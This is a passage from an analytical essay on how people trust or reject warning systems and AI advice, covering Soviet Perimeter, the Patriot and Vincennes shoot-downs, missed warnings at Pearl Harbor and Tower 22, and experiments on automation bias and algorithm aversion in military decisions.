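According to Podvig, a reserve command post could set this in motion only if the leadership had already issued the preliminary command. The post then had to confirm nuclear explosions and establish that both the leadership and the General Staff's central command post were gone. In the version often called the Dead Hand, the launch order would have followed automatically. Soviet documents show that officials discussed such a mode in the 1980s, including the idea of switching it on in a crisis and telling the enemy. The leadership did not support it, and Podvig concludes that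 the system never operated that way, so someone would still have had to assess the situation and decide.

How much freedom that person had is unknown. In the National Security Archive's account, a few military personnel deep underground would launch the command missiles once the conditions were met. Bruce Blair was uneasy about leaving the order to so few people with so much automation around them. They would have had nobody to consult and would have relied on instruments to follow the war above. A crew could have mistaken a communications failure for the destruction of the government, though it would also have needed signs of nuclear explosions to launch.

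But Perimeter, which automated part of the Soviet Union's retaliation, may also have made a mistaken launch less likely earlier in a crisis. Like hidden submarines, it reduced the risk that waiting would leave the country unable to retaliate, so leaders may have had more time to doubt an alarm. This benefit depended on their believing that the system worked and on the preliminary command remaining difficult to issue by mistake. Podvig says that the threshold for issuing that command was "not prohibitively high".

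### Alarms missing from the record

Historians know about these alarms because people survived to record them and others later released the records. An alarm that led to nuclear war would probably have left no records. Less dramatic cases are also missing from the historical record. Before June 1980, NORAD did not record how often its computers and communications equipment transmitted false information, although its spokesmen told Hart and Goldwater that it might happen two or three times a year. The faulty chip had already caused a six-second alarm on 28 May, but the public did not learn of it until 2012. Brown advised Carter to repair the system "with a minimum of publicity".

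The Soviet record is even thinner. Podvig is fairly confident that the most serious incidents are known, but his sources are mostly memoirs, interviews and semi-official histories. In one incident, in January 1978, the commander of a radar site in the Far East ran a training program to impress a visiting party official. The site sent a report of a missile attack from China to every higher command centre, including the General Staff's. The early-warning army cancelled the alarm about seven minutes before the supposed impact.

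These cases suggest that officers are good at rejecting false alarms, at least when they can see the raw data. They do not show how officers would treat a true warning, and weapon crews in conventional wars have sometimes dismissed true warnings.

In the mid-1970s, a malfunction sent the command centres of the Soviet missile forces an automatically generated order to go on combat alert. Only one of about thirty centres obeyed. The others recognised the order as a mistake and ignored the standard procedure. Podvig does not explain how they knew. If they simply found a sudden alert hard to believe, they might have ignored a genuine order too, leaving only one centre ready for an attack.

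## Weapon crews who wrongly trusted or wrongly dismissed their instruments

Air-defence crews make much the same judgement as nuclear warning officers, but far more often and with less at stake. They also face real attacks, and their mistakes usually leave wreckage, recorded data and surviving witnesses. Investigators can therefore establish what the instruments showed and what was really there.

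### The Patriot batteries in Iraq

Patriot is an American ground-based system for shooting down missiles and aircraft. Its computers classify each object the radar tracks, and the crew sees the results as icons on a screen, as MIT Technology Review explains. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries' main job was to stop ballistic missiles. They had no general role against aircraft, but they could fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar signals.

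In the early hours of 23 March 2003, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot crew's screen showed it as an anti-radiation missile heading straight for them. The crew queried it using IFF ("identification friend or foe"), a coded radio signal that a friendly aircraft's equipment should answer automatically. They received no answer, so they fired, killing the Tornado's pilot and navigator.

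The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) explains why Patriot's software mistook the Tornado for a hostile missile. Patriot recognised such missiles by their flight profile and other features, including the lack of an IFF reply. Its criteria were very broad because they had to cover the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, and the Tornado met them as it began its descent. The British board of inquiry thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq.

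The crew had about a minute to decide. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained them to "react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system", and to recognise generic threats rather than Iraqi ones or false alarms. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach their battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The board thought a better picture of the surrounding airspace would have made them more likely to recognise the Tornado as friendly.

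When the crew's IFF query got no reply, they learned almost nothing new, because the software had already counted the lack of a reply as evidence of a missile. The board concluded that the Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit instruments did not show. The battery had also not loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used. The board counted this as a contributory factor, though a power failure might have disabled both modes.

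On 2 April, Patriot missiles destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, according to The Register (2004). This time the system had apparently classified the aircraft as a ballistic missile. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, blamed three shortfalls for the Patriot accidents. The encrypted IFF mode performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises. Air-defence systems shared so little information that a battery could be "very much alone". Patriot also operated largely automatically, which suited heavy missile attacks, but the sky over Iraq was full of friendly aircraft.

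In 30 days of war, the batteries engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles and mistakenly shot down two friendly aircraft, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. That is roughly one mistaken shoot-down per 20,000 sorties, but enemy missiles were so rare that it still amounted to two friendly aircraft for every nine missiles engaged. A single nuclear alarm is weak evidence of an attack for the same reason, because real attacks are so rare.

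The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado and killed its crew had the authority to hold fire, but they had little time, little independent information and good reason to fear that waiting would get them killed. If this was automation bias, they had learned it from the Army. The British board found that they had followed the rules of engagement. According to an Army briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), Patriot officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to track other aircraft had atrophied.

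### Iran Air 655 and the Aegis data

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus flying from Bandar Abbas to Dubai, and killed all 290 people on board. The ship had Aegis, a combat system that links a powerful radar to computers and missiles. *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) uses the case to show that algorithm aversion can be as harmful as automation bias. According to the paper, Aegis correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew rejected the identification.

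The official inquiry, the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), does not support that account. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in his review of the inquiry that Aegis "was never advertised" as able to identify the type of aircraft it was tracking. The crew had to do that themselves, so they had no machine identification to reject. Aegis correctly recorded a steady climb to 13,500 feet and IFF replies only in Mode III, which both civilian and military aircraft use, but the crew came to believe that they were facing an Iranian F-14 fighter in a dive.

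The first mistake was to trust an instrument too much. Under standing instructions, the crew labelled every aircraft coming from Iran "unknown assumed enemy" until they had identified it. The operator responsible for identification checked the airline timetable, but the flight had left 27 minutes late. He then saw a different code, in Mode II, on a separate IFF display, and the ship had intelligence that Iranian F-14s used that code. The investigators concluded that he had left the display pointed at Bandar Abbas airfield for almost 90 seconds while the Airbus flew on. The code probably came from a military aircraft on the ground, whose signal carried unusually far in that day's atmospheric conditions. The main Aegis computers never linked that code to the airliner.

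A report that the aircraft was an F-14 spread quickly over the ship's internal circuits. One officer jumped up and suggested it might be a commercial aircraft, and the captain, Will Rogers, raised a hand to acknowledge him. Rogers had planned to fire when the aircraft was 20 nautical miles away, but he held off because it was emitting no radar signals. The altitudes he heard were correct until it was about 15 miles away. Then an operator began reporting that it was descending, although his own console showed it climbing. Rogers decided to fire 20 to 30 seconds after the first of these reports.

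Navy medical specialists suggested that the operator was so sure he was watching an attack that he unconsciously distorted the data to fit. They called this "scenario fulfillment". The investigators also thought he might have confused range with altitude, or read out ranges that others took for altitudes. Rogers's air-defence adviser had the correct altitude on his console, but passed on the report of a descent without looking. He later explained that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people" he knew to be reliable. Three others supported the report, but Crowe was not sure they had done so independently.

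The investigation supports a narrower claim than the one Kahn and colleagues make. The crew ignored accurate altitude data and believed one another instead. This differs from algorithm aversion because nobody seems to have compared the computer's answer with their own and rejected it, and the adviser never looked at it.

The reviewing officers disagreed about how much the altitude mattered. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the investigation, thought Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the ship's computers. General George Crist of Central Command thought the last report of a rapid descent might have been pivotal. Crowe doubted that it had settled the matter, since an aircraft at that height and distance could still attack and this one had not answered any warnings. All three were American officers judging an American crew, and they found no negligence. A climbing aircraft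 can be hostile, as Crowe argued, but a climb is much less typical of an attack than a dive, and Rogers had already held fire once because a piece of evidence was missing.

The frigate USS Sides was about 18 miles away. Two of its crew recognised the contact as a regular Iranian airline flight and recalled reporting this to the officer in charge of the ship's weapons, who did not remember hearing it. The captain judged that the aircraft was no threat, partly because of its course and lack of radar signals. A crew could therefore reach the right answer from similar data, but the Sides was not in a gun battle and the Airbus was not flying towards it.

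### Two true warnings

Shortly after 7 a.m. on 7 December 1941, two American privates at a mobile radar station on Oahu, Hawaii, detected a large group of aircraft about 130 miles to the north. They telephoned the information centre. An inexperienced lieutenant there knew that a flight of American B-17 bombers was due from California, and he told them not to worry about it. The aircraft were the first wave of the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor, which began just before eight.

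The lieutenant's explanation was a reasonable guess, and the bombers did arrive during the attack. But only a dozen were due, and the first Japanese wave had about 180 aircraft. He didn't ask how many aircraft the radar echo suggested, though asking would have taken seconds and might have exposed the mistake.

The second case, at Tower 22, an American base in Jordan, is less clear. A drone hit the base's living quarters early on 28 January 2024 and killed three soldiers. According to the Iran Times, an intelligence report about 90 minutes earlier had warned that militias were discussing attacks on US forces in the area, and the base's second-in-command told the watch team to "stay vigilant". The radar later picked up an unknown object heading for the base. Nobody assessed it as a threat or ordered people to take cover, and the drone exploded four minutes later.

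Army investigators blamed the operations centre for a "failure to interrogate or assess the unidentified aircraft", according to Ammon News' *Report reveals failures behind attack on U.S. base in Jordan*. The watch team said they had not seen the drone on their screens, only two objects that they took for birds or thought too distant to matter. If one of those objects was the drone, the team dismissed a real warning; otherwise, they may never have noticed the warning. An early military assessment, reported in The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Drone that killed U.S. troops in Jordan probably went undetected*, suggested that the drone had flown too low for the defences to detect. The Army's later finding is better evidence because it followed a full investigation, but it shows only that the team failed to look into a contact.

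The team was not solely to blame. Stars and Stripes (2025) reports that commanders had turned down requests for a radar better at detecting drones and, four months before the attack, for a system that could shoot them down. Officials considered the base less at risk than its neighbour in Syria. The watch team therefore had poor equipment and reason to think they would not need better.

Waking the base would have meant little more than some lost sleep, so under the threshold rule it was worth doing even if an attack was unlikely. But if every passing bird sets off an alarm, soldiers will eventually stop going to the bunkers.

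In an attack in Kuwait on 1 March 2026, by contrast, radar gave no warning. Soldiers at Port Shuaiba had been sheltering since seven in the morning when loudspeakers gave the all-clear at about 9.38. Some 20 minutes later an undetected drone killed six of them, according to The Straits Times' *Army made ‘every effort’ to prevent deaths from Iranian drone in Kuwait* (2026). If the all-clear relied on empty radar screens, it was an example of what Kahn and colleagues call an error of omission, in which people fail to act because a machine gave no alert.

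### What the crews expected to see

| Case | Workload | What the crew expected | Time available | A possible check and its cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Patriot and the Tornado, 2003 | One apparent threat to the battery itself | Missile attacks | About one minute | Wait for the track to change, at the risk of being hit |
| Vincennes, 1988 | A gun battle, a jammed gun and several aircraft to track | An Iranian attack | Under four minutes for the captain | Look at the altitude on a console, which takes seconds |
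| Pearl Harbor radar, 1941 | Light | Friendly bombers | Almost an hour | Ask how many aircraft there were, which takes seconds |
| Tower 22, 2024 | A night watch with most of the base asleep | Little danger to this base | About four minutes | Examine the contact, or wake everyone |

In all four cases, the mistake fitted what the crew or their superiors expected. Those who were ready for an attack mistook harmless aircraft for attackers, and those who expected a quiet morning found an innocent explanation. Lack of time cannot explain all four mistakes, since the lieutenant in Hawaii had most of an hour, and neither can heavy workload.

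Crews are right to consider how likely an attack was before the alarm sounded, but they can misjudge it. In the month before the Vincennes fired, American ships in the Gulf challenged aircraft by radio 150 times. Of these, 125 challenges were to Iranian military aircraft and only two were to airliners, although at least 1,775 commercial flights crossed the region in a single week. A crew that judged air traffic by these challenges would have wrongly thought airliners were rare.

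An Iraqi aircraft's mistaken attack on the American frigate Stark in 1987 also influenced the crew. Afterwards the United States revised its rules to stress that captains did not have to be shot at before responding. Fogarty listed the Stark among the reasons for Rogers's decision. After missing one attack, people are understandably keen not to miss another, which makes them more likely to act on a false alarm.

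Only the Patriot crew took a serious risk by checking. The others could have asked a question or looked at a screen with almost no risk or effort, but they saw no reason to. This is a problem for any safeguard that makes checking a machine optional, since the people who most need to check may already feel sure.

### Dividing the work between people and machines

Patriot's software identified objects, and its crew then decided whether to fire. On the Vincennes, Aegis supplied the tracks, while people identified the Airbus and decided what to do about it. The ship had an automatic rule for labelling some aircraft as assumed enemies, but it applied only at 1,150 knots or more, about three times the Airbus's speed. Only the captain and one other officer could release weapons.

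Machine identification and human identification both led to disaster, so neither is safe in itself. Investigators recommended nearly opposite remedies. The Defense Science Board wanted Patriot operators to have more involvement and control, supported by new software, displays and training. Crowe wanted to make the machine's data harder to overlook, for instance by showing on the large screens whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. In 1988 those screens could not show altitude in real time. He also wanted senior air-defence officers to confirm important reports, especially ones that changed the assessment just before the captain fired.

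The two remedies are compatible, because in both cases the person about to fire needed evidence that had not passed through the same software or colleagues. A Patriot crew could have got it from a working link to other units, and Rogers's adviser from his own console.

Adding people does not necessarily add such a check. Rogers had seated an experienced officer beside him as his air-defence adviser and also had him report to headquarters by radio. A less experienced officer took over the adviser's usual post, and Crist concluded that this had removed a double check on the information reaching Rogers. Many people in the room heard that the aircraft was an F-14, and their agreement made the mistake seem better supported than it was.

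Training was a weakness in both cases. Before reaching the Gulf, the Vincennes crew had practised against simulated missiles, fast boats, terrorist aircraft and a raid by 17 attacking planes. In the simulated raid, they told friend from foe mainly by the encrypted military IFF mode, which would not have helped them recognise an airliner. Patriot crews had also spent much more time practising for attacks than for false alarms. But training only on harmless airliners and broken transponders would prepare crews to dismiss a real attack. Crews need to practise with attacks and false alarms in an order they can't predict, and instructors need to score both firing on harmless aircraft and failing to respond to real attacks.

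### What a handful of accidents cannot show

These cases don't show whether crews overtrust their instruments more often than they undertrust them. They are famous because people died, and inquiries rarely examine crews that correctly ignore a false track or correctly believe a true one. Hindsight also affects how people judge the crews. If the contact had been an F-14 about to attack, the captain of the Vincennes might have received a medal, even though his adviser would have been just as careless about his console.

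The Patriot figures are unusually complete, but they are not enough to show how reliably crews judged their instruments. Crews engaged all nine Iraqi missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, so they dismissed no real attacks of that kind. By the statistical method that Barrett and colleagues used for nuclear war, nine cases without a dismissal are compatible with a true dismissal rate as high as 28 per cent. Assessing how crews handled false alarms requires knowing how often the software labelled a friendly aircraft as a missile and the crew held fire. The crews failed as a safeguard twice, which would be an excellent record if they had also held fire 200 times, but would mean they were no safeguard at all if they had never done so. The Defense Science Board's public summary doesn't give the number, and its full report is secret.

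## Experiments on how people follow and reject machine advice

In an experiment, unlike in an accident, researchers decide when the machine will be wrong, so they can count how often people follow bad advice and ignore good advice. The drawback is that participants know their mistakes won't kill anyone.

### A simulated crisis with North Korea

The experiment that most closely resembles a leader's decision to strike first is in Tao Burga's honours thesis at Brown University. The thesis investigated the risks of integrating AI into nuclear command and control, according to the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's profile *Tao Burga*. Burga asked 113 people to judge five fictional crises between the United States and North Korea. For each crisis, they had a minute and 45 seconds to read 25 early-warning indicators, estimate the chance that North Korea would launch, and decide whether to launch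 a pre-emptive strike. One worrying indicator was a sudden near-silence in communications, which might mean that the enemy had moved to secure channels before an attack. After each of the first four crises, participants learned whether North Korea had launched.

Two of the three groups also saw a risk assessment that they believed came from a language model trained on military data, though Burga had set the assessments himself. In the first four crises, the assessments roughly matched the outcome for both groups, except that one group saw an absurdly high estimate in a calm crisis. In the fifth crisis the indicators looked fairly harmless, but the assessment gave a 67 per cent chance of a North Korean launch and recommended a pre-emptive strike.

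| Group | Share who launched in the fifth crisis |
| --- | --- |
| AI that had been reliable | 31.4% |
| No AI | 8.8% |
| AI that had failed once | 9.1% |

These percentages are consistent only with groups of 35, 34 and 44 people, which means there were 11, three and four launches. The difference between the first two groups is probably not due to chance, but its size is very uncertain because the numbers are so small. The reliable AI could have raised the launch rate by anything from about 10 per cent to more than tenfold.

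The AI seems to have worked mainly by changing what people believed. Participants who had seen it succeed gave higher estimates of the danger themselves. Across the whole experiment, people tended to launch once they put the chance of a North Korean attack above about 61 per cent. By the strike threshold, this is the cutoff for someone who thinks that waiting during a real attack would do nearly two-thirds as much harm as a mistaken strike. Anyone who thought this and accepted the AI's estimate of 67 per cent would have launched without deferring to its recommendation. Leaving the final decision to a person does little to prevent this, because the person is acting on a belief they got from the machine.

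The AI's assessment used only the 25 indicators that participants could see, so it added no new data. Participants who accepted its figure might reasonably have thought that the AI was better at interpreting the indicators, since it had been right four times. But by the method that gave an upper limit of 26 per cent for ten crises, four successes are compatible with an error rate as high as 53 per cent.

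The experiment's most serious gap is that no group received the same advice from a human expert. Perhaps people would have launched just as often if a general had recommended it, in which case Burga measured deference to advisers in general rather than automation bias. Burga acknowledges this. The distinction matters because removing the AI would achieve little if presidents deferred to their commanders just as much.

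The participants were also unlike the people who would make such a decision. Their average age was 27, 68 per cent reported no relevant expertise, and only 7 per cent knew much about nuclear security. Burga thinks that automation bias could be either weaker or stronger in a real crisis. Leaders might take more care and be more reluctant to use nuclear weapons than the public. But they would also be under far more stress, might have relied on the system for years, and could not read through the thousands of indicators behind its estimate. (Two language models that took the same survey also launched more often when the AI advised it.)

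### Flight simulators and false engine fires

Experiments of this kind began with flight simulators in the 1990s. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick established the basic design in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999). Students performed a simulated flight task using gauges they knew were always right. Some also had a very reliable but imperfect computer that monitored the gauges, alerted them to problems and recommended actions.

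When the computer failed to mention a problem, students using it responded 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for students without a computer. When the computer recommended something that the gauges contradicted, students followed the recommendation about 65 per cent of the time. Psychologists call missing a problem because the machine didn't mention it an error of omission, and acting on a machine's wrong advice an error of commission.

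*A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019), by Michael Horowitz, Paul Scharre and Alexander Velez-Green, uses flight-simulation experiments to argue that automation bias is also a risk in nuclear operations. The parallel is fairly close for a warning officer who can check a processed display against more reliable raw sensor data, as participants in the simulations could check an automated aid against their gauges. It is much weaker for a president, who has no instruments to check.

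Professional pilots made similar mistakes. In *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues put airline pilots in a simulator and gave them a false warning of an engine fire, without the other signs a real fire would produce. The pilots who received it shut the engine down. Some later remembered seeing those other signs, so an inquiry that relied on their memories would have concluded that they had checked. The operator on the Vincennes similarly reported a descent that his console did not show.

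Nuclear forces often require two people to act together so that no one can launch alone. This rule may do less to prevent both people from believing the same false warning. In *Automation Bias and Errors* (2000), Skitka and colleagues compared two-person crews with people working alone. They found that the crews were just as likely to miss problems the computer did not flag and to follow its wrong instructions.

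### Cadets and civilians identify aircraft

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants had to decide from the shape of the wings and tail whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. After five practice rounds with feedback, they identified partly hidden aircraft in ten rounds, seeing each for seven or ten seconds. In most rounds, they then received an identification from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether this advice was right and whether they described the adviser as thoroughly tested and trained or as still in testing.

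People who knew the least about AI had a 20 per cent chance of changing their answer after receiving its advice. The chance was 25 per cent for people with a moderate background in AI and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject are overconfident about it. In their view, beginners distrust AI, people with some experience trust it too much, and experts know better when to check it.

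The curve is weaker evidence for this than it looks. Much of the advice was correct, so someone who changed their answer may have been making good use of the AI. Most participants also needed help, since they averaged 2.65 correct answers in five practice rounds and tossing a coin would have averaged 2.5. It is sensible for someone who is guessing to follow a well-tested adviser.

A better measure is whether people changed their answers in the right direction. Horowitz and Kahn looked at switches from a wrong answer to a right one or the reverse. Among people who had done badly in the practice rounds, the share of these switches that corrected a wrong answer rose from about half to nearly 70 per cent as their background in AI increased. This supports the idea that knowledge of AI helps people judge when to take advice.

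The experiment also included a human adviser, which Burga's did not. When the researchers described the adviser as thoroughly tested and trained, people changed their answers more often for a human than for an AI. The reverse happened when the researchers described the adviser as still in testing. People defer to humans as well as machines, so some of the launches in Burga's experiment may well have come from a general tendency to follow advice.

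Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. Their main results cover only the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough to check the AI's advice.

| Result in the easier rounds | Public | Cadets |
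| --- | --- | --- |
| Trials counted | 1,592 | 516 |
| Followed wrong AI advice | 143 (9.0%) | 20 (3.9%) |
| Counted as rejecting correct AI advice | 718 (45.1%) | 229 (44.4%) |
| Estimated chance of following the AI when it was wrong | 18.2% | 8.3% |

The second and fourth rows differ because they have different denominators. The 9.0 and 3.9 per cent are shares of all the trials counted, including those in which the AI was right and there was no wrong advice to follow. The 18.2 and 8.3 per cent are estimates from a regression on the 870 trials in which the AI was wrong, adjusted for age, sex, practice score, and background and trust in AI. These estimates are the better guide to how often people follow wrong advice from a machine. On both measures, the cadets followed it less than half as often as the public.

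The figures for rejecting correct advice are much harder to interpret, because the totals in the table seem to include trials in which the AI agreed with the participant. Kahn and colleagues say they selected trials in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. But without that selection, 702 people with five easy rounds each, 45 per cent of them with AI advice, would produce about 1,580 trials, and the same calculation for the cadets gives about 519. Both numbers are almost exactly the totals in the table. If the totals do include trials in which the AI agreed, someone who identified the aircraft correctly, learned that the AI agreed and kept their answer may have counted as rejecting its advice.

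Even someone who really does keep their answer against correct advice is not necessarily averse to algorithms. They may have seen the tail clearly and felt sure. Kahn and colleagues accept that their measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own answer. It therefore does not reliably support their findings that aversion was far more common than automation bias in both groups and that cadets were just as averse as the public.

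The cadets' resistance to wrong advice looks more solid, but its cause is unclear. Kahn and colleagues suggest that West Point's military and AI training may have helped, though they say they cannot prove it. In their regression, people with a stronger background in AI were not significantly less likely to follow wrong advice. Timing may also have contributed, since the public took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after chatbots had given many people direct experience of plausible-sounding mistakes. Kahn and colleagues reply that the task had not changed and that most people still know little about AI. That may be true of the public, but cadets might still have done worse in 2022.

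The cadets were also better at the task, getting 77 per cent of the practice rounds right compared with 52 per cent for the public. The regression adjusts for this, though five practice rounds are a rough measure of skill. The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when Kahn and colleagues described the adviser as thoroughly tested, but it made little difference whether the adviser was human. The young members of the public responded neither to the description of testing nor to whether the adviser was human.

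Military training can also lead people to trust machines too much. Army researchers quoted in *A Stable Nuclear Future?* described "unwarranted and uncritical trust in automation" among Patriot operators, who had far more training than the cadets. Kahn and colleagues allow for this possibility and hold senior officers at fault if they write procedures that direct soldiers to trust a system too much. A survey cannot detect that kind of pressure when the students taking it have only a few seconds per aircraft and answer to no one.

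### Deciding whether to kill

Misidentifying an aircraft in a survey has no consequences. Colin Holbrook and colleagues tried to make the stakes feel more real in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024). Participants played drone operators. They were first shown pictures of civilians, including children, and of the destruction left by a drone strike. They then saw a rapid series of images marked as enemies or civilians. When one of the images reappeared unmarked, they had to remember how it had been marked and decide whether to fire.

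A robot then agreed or disagreed with each decision at random. When it disagreed, participants reversed their decision in most cases. Their accuracy fell from about 70 per cent before the robot's advice to about 50 per cent after it, which is no better than guessing.

These participants saw an image briefly and could not look at it again. Many people would doubt themselves in that position, whether a person or a machine disagreed with them. The result is therefore most relevant to someone who has to approve a strike without being able to examine the evidence.

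By contrast, soldiers with a more realistic system were averse to the algorithm, according to *Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*. Researchers built a close replica of a decision-support system used in military targeting and tested it in two experiments on 2,015 Israeli military personnel. The abstract, which Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026) reproduces, reports strong evidence of this aversion, especially when a strike would cause heavy collateral damage. Explaining the AI's recommendations reduced the aversion.

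This is probably the best evidence against assuming that soldiers will approve whatever a machine recommends. The sample was large, the participants were military personnel and the interface was realistic. But the participants knew they were in a study, and soldiers may take more care when their judgement is being studied than when they are working through a queue of targets at night.

According to a reader's summary below the abstract, both experiments compared an AI with human analysts, and the preference for humans shrank once participants could see the source data. If so, the experiments measured how much people favor human advice over machine advice, which is different from overreliance. Suppose an AI and a human analyst each recommend 100 strikes and are right about 60, and soldiers approve 80 of the AI's recommendations and 90 of the analyst's. The soldiers favor the analyst, but they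 still approve at least 20 bad strikes on the AI's advice.

Reluctance over collateral damage can also be reasonable. When a wrong strike would kill more bystanders, an officer should want more certainty that the target is real. This reluctance is a bias only if the officer demands more certainty from the AI than from an equally accurate human.

It is also unclear whether explanations help. According to the abstract, they led to more thoughtful evaluation and less aversion, but greater willingness to accept recommendations is an improvement only when the recommendations are sound. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti as finding that simplistic or very demanding explanations can increase misplaced trust, particularly among people who know little about AI. Explanations are most likely to help when they give an officer something to verify, such as the intercepted message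 or image behind a recommendation.

### Why a more accurate machine can be harder to check

People who supervise machines can become more prone to automation bias as the machines improve, even though there are fewer mistakes to follow. A 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, quoted by Kahn and colleagues, found that people made more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate system than with one whose accuracy varied.

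In the classic study *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993), Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh had participants fly a simulated aircraft and manage its fuel while an automated system monitored the engines. Participants noticed only about a third of the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant, but about four-fifths when its reliability kept changing. Missed failures largely disappeared when monitoring the engines was their only job.

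Checking less is partly reasonable. If a machine is wrong once in a thousand cases, a person with other work to do has little reason to examine every one, because checking takes time and almost never finds an error. The person also gets less practice at recognising errors and comes to expect strange results to be right.

A more accurate machine may still make decisions safer, even if its reviewer becomes less careful. Suppose that a machine makes 1,000 errors in 10,000 recommendations and its reviewer catches 95 per cent of them, so that 50 get through. A new machine makes only 100 errors in the same number of recommendations. If the reviewer relaxes and catches 80 per cent, 20 get through. If the reviewer catches only 40 per cent, 60 get through, which is more than with the old machine. The new machine leads to more uncaught errors when the share that the reviewer misses rises by a larger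 factor than the number of errors falls.

The same reasoning applies to the students in the 1999 flight experiment. They missed 3 per cent of events without a computer, and with one they missed 41 per cent of the events it failed to flag. If they always noticed the events it did flag, they would miss fewer events overall with the computer as long as it failed to flag less than about 7 per cent of them. Many automated systems are much better than that, so automation bias alone is not a reason to remove them.

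Counting errors in this way treats them all as equally important, which they are not in nuclear warning. Crews could come to trust a system because it had correctly identified thousands of test missiles and space launches, then see it fail in the first real crisis because the enemy behaved in a way not covered by those earlier cases. Their trust would be strongest in the crisis, when they had the least evidence for it, because the system's record came mostly from easier cases.

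### Training with deliberate failures

A single bad failure by the AI in the earlier rounds brought the launch rate in Burga's third group down to 9.1 per cent, almost the same as the 8.8 per cent among people with no AI. The AI's assessment also no longer significantly affected the group's own estimates of the danger. Burga suggests that operators should experience simulated failures in training, but calls the evidence tentative.

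In the veto calculation, the value of a human check depended on *c*/*a*, where *c* is the chance of vetoing a false alarm and *a* is the chance of vetoing a true one. If a refusal to launch counts as a veto, seeing the AI fail raised *c* from about 69 to 91 per cent. The experiment could not measure the effect on *a*, because the AI's advice in the final crisis always contradicted the visible evidence. Participants would have refused to launch whether they had learned to compare the AI with the indicators or had stopped listening to it.

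Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey showed in *Algorithm Aversion* (2015) that people who had watched an algorithm make mistakes became less willing to use it, even when they had seen it outperform a human forecaster. Training operators on a machine's failures could therefore replace automation bias with algorithm aversion. A test containing only false alarms would not reveal this problem, because rejecting the machine's advice would always be correct.

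*Misuse of Automated Decision Aids* (2008), by Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey, provides better evidence because it measured whether people checked the machine's advice. In the experiment, 24 people ran a simulated process-control system with software that diagnosed faults. Those who had experienced failures of the software in training looked at more of the raw data before accepting its diagnosis than those who had only been warned that it could fail. The training did not entirely remove the risk of following a false diagnosis. But unlike blanket distrust, looking at more data helps people recognise correct advice as well as wrong advice.

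Burga's participants also saw the failure only minutes before the test. A warning officer might go years between a training exercise and a serious false alarm, with thousands of correct reports in between to restore their confidence. The experiment doesn't show how often the lesson would need repeating. The earlier failure and the one in the test were also both estimates that were far too high, so participants may have learned to doubt alarming assessments but not reassuring ones.

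In the two-person experiment by Skitka and colleagues, training about automation bias reduced how often people followed wrong instructions, but not how often they missed a problem because the computer gave no alert. When no alert appears, people have nothing to prompt them to check, as they would with an instruction on the screen.

Holding people accountable is another possible remedy, but the results are mixed. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick told some students that they would have to account for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions, and these students made fewer errors of both kinds. A similar instruction had no significant effect on the professional pilots, perhaps because they already felt responsible, though the pilots who reported the strongest sense of responsibility checked more. It probably also matters what people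 must account for, since an officer who has to justify every decision, and not just an override, has a reason to look at the evidence.

### Whether the pair does better than either alone

*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024), by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, only partly supports the Pentagon's faith in combining people and AI. It reviews 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two alone. The losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks, rather than tasks such as creating text or images.

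Whether people and AI did better together than either did alone depended on which was better to begin with. In one experiment on recognising fake hotel reviews, the AI alone was right 73 per cent of the time, people alone 55 per cent, and the two together 69 per cent. People who were poor at spotting fake reviews were also poor at judging when to overrule the AI. In an experiment on classifying birds, people alone scored 81 per cent and the AI 73 per cent, but together they reached 90 per cent. People who knew the subject could tell which of the AI's suggestions to accept.

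This supports part of Hill and Gerras's case for letting the machine decide. Adding a reviewer tended to reduce accuracy in tasks where the AI outperformed the reviewer, and AI has improved a great deal since these experiments, so it will now outperform the reviewer in more tasks. For a narrow, frequent task such as classifying radar tracks, an army could measure all three options and might find that the reviewer reduced accuracy.

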